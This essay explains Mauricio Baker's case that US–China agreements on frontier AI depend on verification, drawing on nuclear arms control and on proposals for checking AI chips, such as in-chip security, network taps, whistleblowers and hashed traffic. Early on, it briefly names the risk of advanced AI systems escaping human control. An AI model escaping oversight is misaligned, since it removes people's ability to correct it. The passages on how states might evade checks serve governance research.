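# Mauricio Baker's case that US–China AI agreements depend on verification

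## What does Baker claim, and why would rivals need to check on each other?

Mauricio Baker, an AI policy researcher, studies how countries could check each other's compliance with an international agreement on artificial intelligence. He argues that rivals such as the United States and China may refuse to limit their most advanced AI, or may agree to limits and then break them, unless each can check whether the other is complying. He is a fellow at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and a doctoral student in engineering science at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Mauricio Baker*.

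Baker makes this argument in two works. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is a study of how states have checked whether others kept their nuclear promises. He did most of the research for it as a contractor for OpenAI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is longer and more technical, and is about how states could check the use of AI chips. Baker wrote most of it, with co-authors Gabriel Kulp and Lennart Heim of RAND, Oliver Marks of the University of Bristol and Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The five note that authorship does not commit each of them to every claim.

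Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement between states follow its rules. It is separate from enforcement, which means penalising or stopping a party that has broken them. In nuclear non-proliferation, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, and the governments decide what to do.

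Baker is interested in rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Training such a model and running it for millions of users takes a vast amount of computation, or compute, on specialised chips. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. One rule they have in mind would require developers to test how much a new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. In 2023, Baker imagined a few leading countries agreeing to require an independent safety auditor's approval before certain high-risk training runs.

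### From shared dangers to mutual checks

Baker and colleagues start with dangers that cross borders. Advanced AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, and people could lose control of highly capable systems. Rivals have cooperated against threats this large before. Baker and colleagues cite the diplomacy that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the international response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or an alarming experimental result could also prompt cooperation.

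A state that restrains itself alone, however, may lose some strategic strength and, against some dangers, gain little safety in return. The five authors give the example of an AI system that, without secure development, would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction or would escape control and do damage worldwide. If only one country takes care, its people are still exposed to the hazard from everyone else's systems, and its own AI industry is weaker than before. The authors rightly apply this reasoning only to some risks. A country that makes its own hospital software more reliable benefits whatever its rivals do, so it doesn't need a treaty for that.

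Where the danger does cross borders, a government has good reason to want to know what the other side is doing before it commits to an agreement and afterwards. Baker and colleagues therefore conclude that verification "could be crucial" both for reaching agreements on AI and for keeping them.

They argue that fear of one-sided restraint already shapes policy, citing lawmakers in both countries who appeared to be backing away from stricter rules on large-scale AI. In Washington, technology lobbyists argued that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. Senior legislators from both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals, and one warned that over-aggressive regulation would mean "ceding ground to China". The Chinese government also backed away from stricter proposals, amid discussion in which failure to develop was considered the greatest threat to security.

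These examples, from 2023 and 2024, support only part of the argument by showing that worry about a rival can weaken rules at home. Inspections of Chinese data centres might not have changed any votes in Congress, since technology companies may have commercial reasons to oppose regulation whatever China does.

Companies face a similar pressure. Baker and colleagues list cases in which leading AI developers fell short of promises to invest in safety or rushed products to market. Within one country, though, a regulator can impose the same rule on every company and send in inspectors. No regulator has that power over the United States and China, so they would have to check on each other or agree on a third party to do it.

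Checks could be useful even without a treaty on AI safety. When the five authors wrote, the United States was restricting exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which affected harmless uses as well as the military ones it meant to stop. The authors suggest that if American officials could verify what buyers did with the chips, companies might sell more of them without compromising the security aims of the restrictions.

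### Two games of trust and cheating

Baker argues in a footnote to the 2023 study that when monitoring is weak, states are less deterred from cheating and have more reason to cheat first, in case the other side is about to. Their rivals are also less likely to stop them if they do. He assumes that the parties will probably recognise a weak monitoring system, because experts scrutinise important ones closely, and that without effective monitoring, states will face the incentives of either a prisoner's dilemma or a "low-trust assurance game". Both terms come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

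In an assurance game, each side likes mutual restraint best, but does badly if it holds back while the other races ahead. Trust is low when each side doubts the other's restraint so much that racing looks like the better choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both race than if both hold back. The payoffs below are illustrative and do not come from Baker. Higher numbers are better for the side making the choice.

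| What the two sides do | Payoff in the assurance game | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 3 |
| This side races, the other restrains itself | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| This side restrains itself, the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, let *p* be one government's estimate of the probability that the other will comply. Its expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Restraint is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that estimates the probability at 60 per cent will race, because it expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from restraint, even though both governments would prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If the other government suspects these doubts, it has reason to lower its own estimate too. Pre-emptive cheating of the kind in Baker's footnote can therefore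 start without ill will on either side.

Verification helps by raising *p*. Suppose the government at 60 per cent has a check that exposes a cheat half the time and never gives a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, that rules out half of the original 40 per cent chance of cheating, so the probability of compliance rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. Even this rather poor check is enough to make restraint worthwhile, because the government was already close to the threshold. Baker and colleagues accept that a verifier will never be completely certain, and mention 90 per cent confidence as a level that might be enough. To get from 60 to 90 per cent, the check would have to expose five cheats in six.

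Trust does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is sure its rival will comply still gains by cheating, which yields 5 rather than 3. Only the prospect of detection can deter it. If detection ends the agreement and both sides race, a cheater who is caught gets 1. With a probability of detection *q*, cheating yields 5(1 − *q*) + *q* on average, or 5 − 4*q*. Complying yields 3, so cheating is the worse choice only when *q* is above one-half.

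### Why detection needs a penalty behind it

That result depends on what happens after detection. Suppose a state caught cheating still ends up with 4, perhaps because the other side only protests, or because the cheating is discovered after it has produced a commanding lead. Cheating is then worth 5 − *q*, which never falls below 4, so even perfect detection fails to deter it. If a state caught cheating instead ends up with −5, a detection rate just above 20 per cent is enough to deter it. Severe punishment can therefore make up for patchy monitoring, up to a point.

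Baker and colleagues treat verification as detecting parties that do not comply. Penalising or stopping those parties is a separate step, which they leave largely outside their study, though they do list options for it. The injured state could stop complying too, impose sanctions or export controls, or withdraw security guarantees or a promised share in the benefits of AI. The most extreme options are cyber attacks and military strikes. All of these also hurt the state that uses them, so Baker and colleagues want the threat alone to deter cheating.

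A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Between two nuclear-armed powers, a threat to bomb a data centre is much harder to believe than a threat to resume the AI race. The second threat is believable, but resuming the race would be a mild punishment for a state that has already gained a year's head start. How quickly violations are detected may therefore matter as much as how often they are detected. Baker wrote in 2023 that states must be able to catch violators "quickly and reliably".

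Some technology could both check compliance and enforce it. For example, tamper-proof hardware could block prohibited work on the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such tools because they would give power to whoever controls them, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

Actual findings would also be less clear than the "detected" and "undetected" of a simple game. For ambiguous signs, the five authors propose increasingly severe steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the computers in question or a partial penalty. A state could not escape by shutting inspectors out, because the other states could presume it had something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

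Baker assumes, but does not derive, that states without good monitoring would be in one of these two games, and much of his argument depends on this assumption. If a government were convinced that its own racing endangered it more than a rival's lead did, it would hold back even without inspectors. If it valued supremacy above everything else, no realistic penalty might be enough to deter it. Verification can change decisions only between those extremes, where a government would accept mutual restraint but fears that the other side will cheat, or is itself tempted to cheat.

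### What "bottleneck" can mean

Baker describes verification in more guarded terms than "bottleneck", which is an ambiguous label for his view. It could mean that states cannot reach or keep an agreement without verification. It could mean that verification is the only thing missing, so that a treaty would follow once the technology worked. Or it could mean that verification takes longer to prepare than anything else a treaty needs.

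Baker and colleagues make their firmest claim about enforcement, calling verification "essential" to making it timely and effective. This is nearly a truism, since nobody can punish a violation that nobody has noticed. They are more tentative about whether agreements themselves need verification, writing that managing the risks of frontier AI "may require" international cooperation, which "may require" verification. Some hedging is warranted, because states have concluded arms agreements without it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and Baker and colleagues add that it "has been notoriously violated". One treaty can't prove that the lack of inspections caused the violations, but the case suggests that verification is needed more to ensure states comply with an agreement than to get them to sign one.

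Baker argues that verification would not be enough. In 2023 he called it "far from the only issue" that might put common rules out of reach or make them unwise, though possibly "a particularly thorny issue". International tension or a lack of political will could make a treaty fail even if every clause were easy to check. The rules might also be ineffective. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors established that a developer had trained a model with less than the permitted amount of compute, somebody would still have to work out whether that limit dealt with the danger.

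Baker argues that preparation is urgent because political will can arrive suddenly after a crisis, while hardware takes time to develop and test. In his 2023 study, he recommends that governments and researchers develop secure and affordable ways of checking hardware without exposing private data, and that they set up a first, incomplete verification system whose gaps states could close quickly "if and when the political will arises". He expects states to reject monitoring that gives away too many industrial or state secrets, so the methods have to be acceptable to the party under inspection as well as the inspector.

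In their 2025 work, Baker and colleagues make the same point about timing in more technical detail. They describe six largely independent approaches, and those that rely on chips, or on devices attached to chips, will probably remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. They want researchers to build and pilot the tools, and world-class experts then to try to break them, before manufacturers are asked to adopt them. In early 2025 most of the specific problems on their list were receiving little or no work. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start much sooner, so the long wait applies only to the technical methods. Baker argues that the research has to begin before governments want the results, but he does not say that verification takes longer than every other part of a treaty.

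Baker also recruits people to work on verification. The page *Mauricio Baker* on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, offers trainees a choice of unsolved problems in checking compliance with a hypothetical AI treaty. One is to model in detail how a chip's power draw relates to how much useful work it is doing.

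## What does the history of nuclear arms control show about verification?

Baker studies nuclear arms control because states have done more to check each other's promises there than in any other field. He counts more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements with verification requirements. Outside the nuclear field, he finds only two major post-war arms control agreements with such requirements, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe. His 2023 study groups the nuclear agreements into treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each group, he examines how states checked compliance, how often the checks failed and what negotiators argued about.

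The most important treaty in the first family is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and agreed to IAEA safeguards, under which each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, measure radiation, and install seals and cameras. They precisely measure only a random sample, large enough to give a 90 to 95 per cent chance of noticing if a state removes a bomb's worth of the most sensitive material. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a bomb's worth, a figure critics consider too high.

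The United States and the Soviet Union at first watched each other's missiles only by satellite and, presumably, through spies. They began to exchange lists of missiles and inspect each other's bases under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Test bans can be verified less intrusively, because about 300 sensor stations around the world can pick up the waves and airborne particles from a nuclear explosion.

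### A good record with few hard tests

Baker finds that the strongest widely used system in each family has had no known major failure. His record runs to early 2023.

| Family | Strongest system | Serious violations known to have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access | Undeclared nuclear work in Iran, which inspectors confirmed by taking samples at three sites |
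| US–Soviet/Russian limits | Data exchanges, inspections and satellites under the INF Treaty, START I and New START | One banned Russian missile, which the United States detected |
| Test bans | The international sensor network | None by a state that had signed a ban; the network detected all six North Korean tests |

The table lists very few violations, so the evidence is thinner than "no known major failure" suggests. Selection effects weaken it further. States strengthened their systems after failures, so the strongest system is usually the newest and has had the least time to fail. A state that plans to cheat can also decline an Additional Protocol, which is voluntary.

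The public also would not know about a violation that stayed secret. Baker replies that states usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, and so have reason to reveal them. He acknowledges South Africa as an exception. It built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and told the world only in 1993, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023).

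American officials accused Russia about five years after it began developing the missile. Five years later, they said Russia had deployed fewer than 100, less than a fifteenth of the number of intermediate-range missiles the Soviet Union had before the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that the monitoring was adequate. The treaty still collapsed in 2019, which *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) attributes partly to the parties' failure to make full use of the joint commission set up to settle such disputes.

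The older form of safeguards has a longer and more mixed record. In about half a century, no state is known to have tried to remove a significant quantity of material from a declared site. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities elsewhere, and the safeguards failed to detect them.

### How Iraq hid a weapons programme beside its inspectors

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where they saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Newspapers had speculated for years about the rest, but the agency had no hard information. Iraq was running part of a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited.

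The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered immediate inspections of sites that Iraq declared and any others that a special UN commission chose, according to an IAEA chronology (1991). The Iraqi authorities hid or destroyed evidence. They maintained until 21 October that the Al Atheer site was only a materials production centre, then admitted that it also served the weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors had extraordinary powers but had still not found everything by August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, left the country. Much of what outsiders know about Iraq's centrifuges and bomb design came out after he left.

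A speaker told an IAEA meeting in 1991 that Iraq's existing agreement required it to declare its hidden nuclear work. Inspectors had to check Iraq's declaration but had few ways to find what it left out. Baker reports four explanations that experts give for this gap. The negotiators who designed the system around 1970 expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. They also thought most states would struggle to build an independent supply of nuclear fuel, considered far-reaching inspections politically unacceptable, and knew of no good method for finding hidden facilities. Baker notes that experts usually offer these explanations with little evidence. The IAEA could formally demand a special inspection, but in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation.

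After the discovery, the IAEA started using powers it already had, such as wiping surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The Additional Protocol followed on 15 May 1997, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including centrifuge factories and uranium mines, and inspectors may take samples almost anywhere in the country. Adoption has been slow because each state has to ratify its own protocol. Checking also takes time. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force had undeclared material or activities.

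Inspectors have also continued to depend on intelligence agencies. The IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities in four states. It went to three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and the fourth was Iraq, after its defeat. Governments have reason to distrust a rival's intelligence service, so the inspectors' main contribution in these cases may have been to turn an accusation into a finding that others could accept.

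### Counting warheads without seeing them

Giving inspectors more access can undermine a deal, because they may learn things that help their own side in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. In their mathematical model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it, detecting an attempt to arm with probability *τ*. For a deal to work, *τ* must be high enough to deter cheating, and this minimum is higher if secret arming would be quick or decisive. But the inspections that raise *τ* also expose other secrets. If *τ* exceeds some maximum, the monitoring state gains more from exploiting what it has learned than from keeping the deal. If satellites and spies alone can bring *τ* to the minimum, the states don't need inspections. Otherwise, a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

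Coe and Vaynman's bleakest example is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. Inspections could therefore endanger him, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt. By contrast, South Africa, which had already given up its weapons, offered inspectors access "any time, anywhere", and the IAEA could verify that its programme was over. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the threat to Saddam's regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. That seems too confident, since Washington had other reasons to want him gone.

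Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between openness and security. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting INF inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides eventually agreed to narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Under New START, signed in 2010, the inspected side opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without studying their shape.

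States also became used to inspections gradually. The IAEA began with research reactors, extended its safeguards to all declared facilities in a state, and took on undeclared ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range missiles, which mattered more to their security. Baker finds that all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. But weak systems can also persist, as the slow spread of the Additional Protocol shows. He therefore wants early systems to have flexible powers. The IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, while those that needed approval from national legislatures took years longer.

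### Treaties agreed without inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) in 1972 without inspections, which the Soviets had rejected for fear of espionage. SALT I shows that treaties don't always need inspectors, but it is weak evidence that they can do without verification. Coe and Vaynman point out that similar talks on a missile freeze had failed in 1964, and they attribute the later success to better satellites.

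The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads is a more awkward case because it had no verification provisions of its own. While START I remained in force, its inspections supplied some of the missing information. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently check Russian compliance after START I ended, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because its arsenal was expensive to maintain. The treaty's limits applied for only one day. Governments could sign it without good monitoring because they saw little temptation to cheat and had promised rather little.

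Verification mattered less to the United States in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, partly because it had already given up its biological weapons, which the Nixon administration considered of little military use. The Soviet Union also signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Verification has probably had its clearest effect on how much treaties cover. In the talks that led to the 1963 test ban, the two superpowers discussed ending all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, as Mayhew and colleagues explain. They instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance, and continued testing underground. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see during construction. They reached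 no such agreement on armies or aircraft, whose numbers were much harder to check without inspections. In these cases weak verification led to narrower agreements, though a government that strongly wants a treaty can usually find a narrow one to sign.

Political conditions also matter, and some researchers put them first. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, studied 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Inspectors still knew how to do their job, so a lack of technology cannot explain the drop. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable. Their count came from a two-day research event and does not separate treaties that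 needed oversight from those that could do without it.

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), disagrees about trust. She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival's intentions less certain. States that had relied on an informal understanding then "hedge" with a lightly monitored agreement, while those that had expected to be cheated may take a risk on cooperation, but only with intensive monitoring. When Washington and Moscow were finishing the INF Treaty in 1987, American officials were unsure about the new Soviet leadership, and Soviet advisers were watching Ronald Reagan's position weaken at home. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped the two sides reach agreement. If she is right, verification is most useful to governments that have begun to doubt their worst assumptions about each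 other, and they need it because they do not yet trust each other.

### From uranium to AI chips

Baker recommends that states prepare secure and affordable inspection methods and an early verification system that they can extend. If they do, he expects the main foreseeable difficulties with verifying AI agreements to be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. For example, states might object to revealing where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons.

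In an appendix, Baker sketches how states could keep track of AI chips, as an illustration rather than a policy proposal. Every country would report its cutting-edge chips, each with a unique identifier, and the machines that make them, and would keep the chips in approved places. A factory might make more chips than it reports, so inspectors would put meters on the machines and watch the gates, as they did at Votkinsk. A data centre might secretly send chips elsewhere, so inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see the chips. Cameras would follow shipments, and old chips might have to stay in storage until they were obsolete and could be destroyed. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden stocks and three against tampering with declared chips. He thinks some layers could each catch at least 90 per cent of attempts, but this is a judgement, and a government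 that controls a factory might defeat several layers together.

Baker also estimates the cost. Suppose that *N* chips exist and that a serious violation would involve *M* of them. If inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the probability that they miss all *M* is (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ. To detect the violation with probability *p*, they need

*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*).

Baker assumes that there are 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed, and that a violation uses 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. He estimates that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year, so the higher figure is about three and a half times the nuclear workload. In a separate calculation, he makes the extreme assumption that AI chips account for the whole world economy,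 and estimates that interrupting data centres would cost 0.006 per cent of world output, compared with 0.002 per cent for nuclear plants.

Baker warns that these figures are very rough and depend heavily on the size of the violation. If better algorithms let a developer do something dangerous with 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine almost 5.8 million chips a year. Random sampling also covers only chips on the list, so Baker's scheme relies heavily on the checks on factories and shipments. Inspectors in Iraq had the same problem with undeclared buildings.

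### Where the nuclear analogy is weak

Baker lists several differences between nuclear arms control and AI. Nuclear negotiators had seen what the weapons could do, whereas some of AI's risks were still speculative when he wrote in 2023. He therefore thought states would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI, at least until the dangers became more pressing. Enriching uranium also scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth long afterwards, and he knows of no obvious equivalent for software. However, AI verification benefits from the dominance of a few companies in advanced chip production, while uranium and nuclear plants are more widely spread.

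Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI changes too fast for inspection rules to stay fixed for decades, as those for chemical weapons largely have. Recruiting inspectors would also be hard, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The three authors also consider AI's mix of civilian and military uses a greater obstacle than any in earlier arms control, and contrast it with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. Uranium is a fairer comparison, since it can fuel a power station or a bomb, and inspectors have managed to check it for decades.

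Nuclear inspectors checked compliance by measuring nuclear material. They never had to establish what a computer was doing, and Baker accepts that their methods offer no obvious model for doing so. Counting chips could show that a country had not hidden a data centre, but inspectors would need another way to tell whether the declared chips were training a medical model or a cyber weapon.

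## How could AI chips be checked without revealing secrets?

To find out what a data centre is computing, inspectors would need to examine some of an AI company's most valuable secrets, including its code, its training data and its model's weights. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a finished model, and a thief could copy them. Baker and colleagues looked for checks that would protect these secrets and still work against a government determined to cheat. In their terms, the Prover must show that it complies, and the Verifier checks. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country could be both.

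The five authors propose tracking chips because the other things AI developers need are harder to follow. Data and algorithms take up very little space. Generating electricity requires power plants, but electricity has so many uses that a Verifier would have to examine much of ordinary life to account for it all. High-end AI chips have fewer uses, and frontier work takes thousands of them. If a Verifier can match nearly all of the chips' working time to permitted activities, little time is left for a large violation.

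### Four ways to break one rule

Under the rule that a frontier model must pass a weapons-risk test before wide release, companies would have to declare their large groups of chips, known as clusters, and what they used them for. Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's job into four subgoals, each of which blocks a different way to cheat.

| Subgoal | What the Verifier must establish | How a developer could break the weapons-test rule |
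|---|---|---|
| 1A | The Prover did the declared work as reported | It submits a harmless model for testing and releases a different one |
| 1B | The declared work meets the rules | It openly declares a model that fails the test or never took it |
| 2A | Declared data centres do no large-scale undeclared work | It runs an untested model on chips that it says are doing something else |
| 2B | No large cluster is hidden | It runs the untested model in a data centre the Verifier doesn't know about |

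If the Verifier achieves all four, no large-scale violation is possible. Simpler rules need fewer checks. For example, a limit on how many chips a country may own requires only 2B, because it doesn't matter what the chips are doing.

A cheat needs only one gap in the verification system. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of detection are 90 per cent for 1A, 80 per cent for 1B, 95 per cent for 2A and 40 per cent for 2B. A sensible cheat would choose 2B and build a hidden data centre, so the whole system would have only a 40 per cent chance of catching it, and better tests of declared models would not raise that chance.

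A second way of finding hidden data centres would help, but how much depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first. If it has a 50 per cent chance of success and works independently of the first, both fail 30 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.5), and the chance of detection rises from 40 to 70 per cent. If their failures overlap as much as possible, it rises only to 50 per cent. Two kinds of aerial photograph, for example, might both miss a data centre built underground.

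The weakest-link rule is an approximation, because a state could cheat a little in several places at once. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal below the overall limit, perhaps at half of it.

They also want several layers of verification. A layer is a set of similar methods that could cover all four subgoals by itself. They identify six layers and assess them as follows.

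| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The most direct view of what chips do | Flaws are hard to find and repair | Early versions on sale, but probably open to hacking |
| Network taps | Could be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Analysis of the data unsolved |
| Analog sensors | Could be added to existing chips | Imprecise | Analysis of the data unsolved |
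| Whistleblower programmes | Need no new technology | A small, loyal group may keep quiet | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Simple and familiar | Staff may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Can work without the other side's cooperation | Other countries may be unable to confirm the findings | Already in use |

### Security features inside the chip

The first layer depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with system software that carries an approved digital signature. States could approve software that makes every chip keep a signed record of the code and data behind each model. Under the weapons-test rule, these records would show whether the model that passed the test was the one serving customers. Each chip could also store a running count of its records, so the Verifier would notice if the Prover deleted one.

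The test could use Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets several parties combine their secrets for one agreed purpose. The developer supplies its model and the Verifier supplies its test questions, both in encrypted form. Both sides can read the testing program's code beforehand. The hardware gives only that program access to the secrets and signs the result to prove where it came from.

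The program can be written to release only "pass" or "fail", which is a single bit of information. A large model can take up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, so the Verifier cannot steal the model through the test result. The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot prepare its model for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used early versions of this technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools.

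All of this assumes that the chip is secure, but chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2024 alone, according to Intel, people found 55 vulnerabilities in technologies of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

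Rival states would also distrust each other's chipmakers. A Verifier could take a random sample of chips apart, layer by layer, and scan them under a microscope. It would then have to confirm that the scanned circuits match the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. They consider the security problems severe enough to look for alternatives outside the chip.

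### Devices attached to the chips

A network tap copies data travelling between chips or servers. The Verifier could compare a random sample of this traffic with what the declared work should have produced. Sampling is necessary because a link carrying a terabyte a second would fill an ordinary drive every second. The fastest links are proprietary or packaged together with the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign them to allow tapping. Links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less. Nobody has worked out how to show from either kind of traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

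Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. As a second check, the Verifier would repeat random pieces of the declared work on computers it trusts. The Verifier would supply and run these computers, but the Prover would control what left the building, to protect the developer's secrets. Once the Verifier is satisfied that the declared work is genuine, it can check whether that work accounts for all the chip time.

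One way to do this is to calculate

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Imagine 10,000 chips that run for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours in all. If the Verifier assumes 50 per cent utilisation and the declared work explains 8 million chip-hours, 2 million are missing. The developer may have used them for a secret project. But if its engineers managed only 40 per cent utilisation, the same work explains all 10 million.

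Real utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, so this uncertainty is a serious problem. The Verifier could narrow it by modelling the work more closely or by helping an honest developer become more efficient. Records of power use over time might also distinguish one kind of work from another. Researchers have begun to collect the data this would require. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings from NVIDIA chips that include training hidden within declared work for customers.

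Taps and power meters cannot find undeclared data centres. To address this, Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory onwards, or put them in tamper-proof servers that cannot do prohibited work. Precise monitoring might also require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip.

### The people who would know

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. Both numbers probably leave out some of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

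A whistleblower may be afraid to contact the Verifier, especially under a government that watches its engineers. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies send all relevant staff to the Verifier's office for regular visits of equal length, so that an informer would not stand out. Employees could read the parts of their employer's declaration about their own work and say privately whether they are true. Interviews might also expose people who did not intend to reveal anything. Intelligence agencies could keep looking for evidence.

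Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a small group of carefully chosen and closely watched employees. AI may also do more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could talk. But cheating the hardware checks would require engineers, which would give the Verifier more potential informants.

### What researchers have added in 2026

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that researchers should largely stop trying to make advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect. Cankaya instead describes a system that could be added to existing data centres. The paper is a working draft, and Baker gave feedback on it.

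Taps on the links between a group of AI chips and the outside world would turn the traffic into hashes, short strings of digits that act as fingerprints. Anyone who has the original data can check whether it matches a hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash alone. The Verifier would receive only the hashes, and the Prover would keep the data.

Later, the Verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the Prover would have to enter the matching data into an isolated computer system inside its own data centre. There, at least three sets of computers would repeat the work and test it against the rules. The Prover would trust one set, the Verifier another and a third party the last, and the system would release a verdict only if their answers agreed. Simple glass splitters would give both sides a copy of every outgoing message, so the Prover could check that the Verifier's equipment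 was not sending out secrets.

If 3,000 random checks find no false report, the Verifier can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of reports are false, however large the data centre. This holds only for activity that the taps record, so guards and sensors would still have to ensure that data could not leave by another route.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed design for the taps. Their device would also remove places in the traffic where a Prover could hide messages. They have tested it only as a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built hardware that does part of the job at that speed. The design would help with subgoals 1A and 2A, but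 it would not help find hidden data centres.

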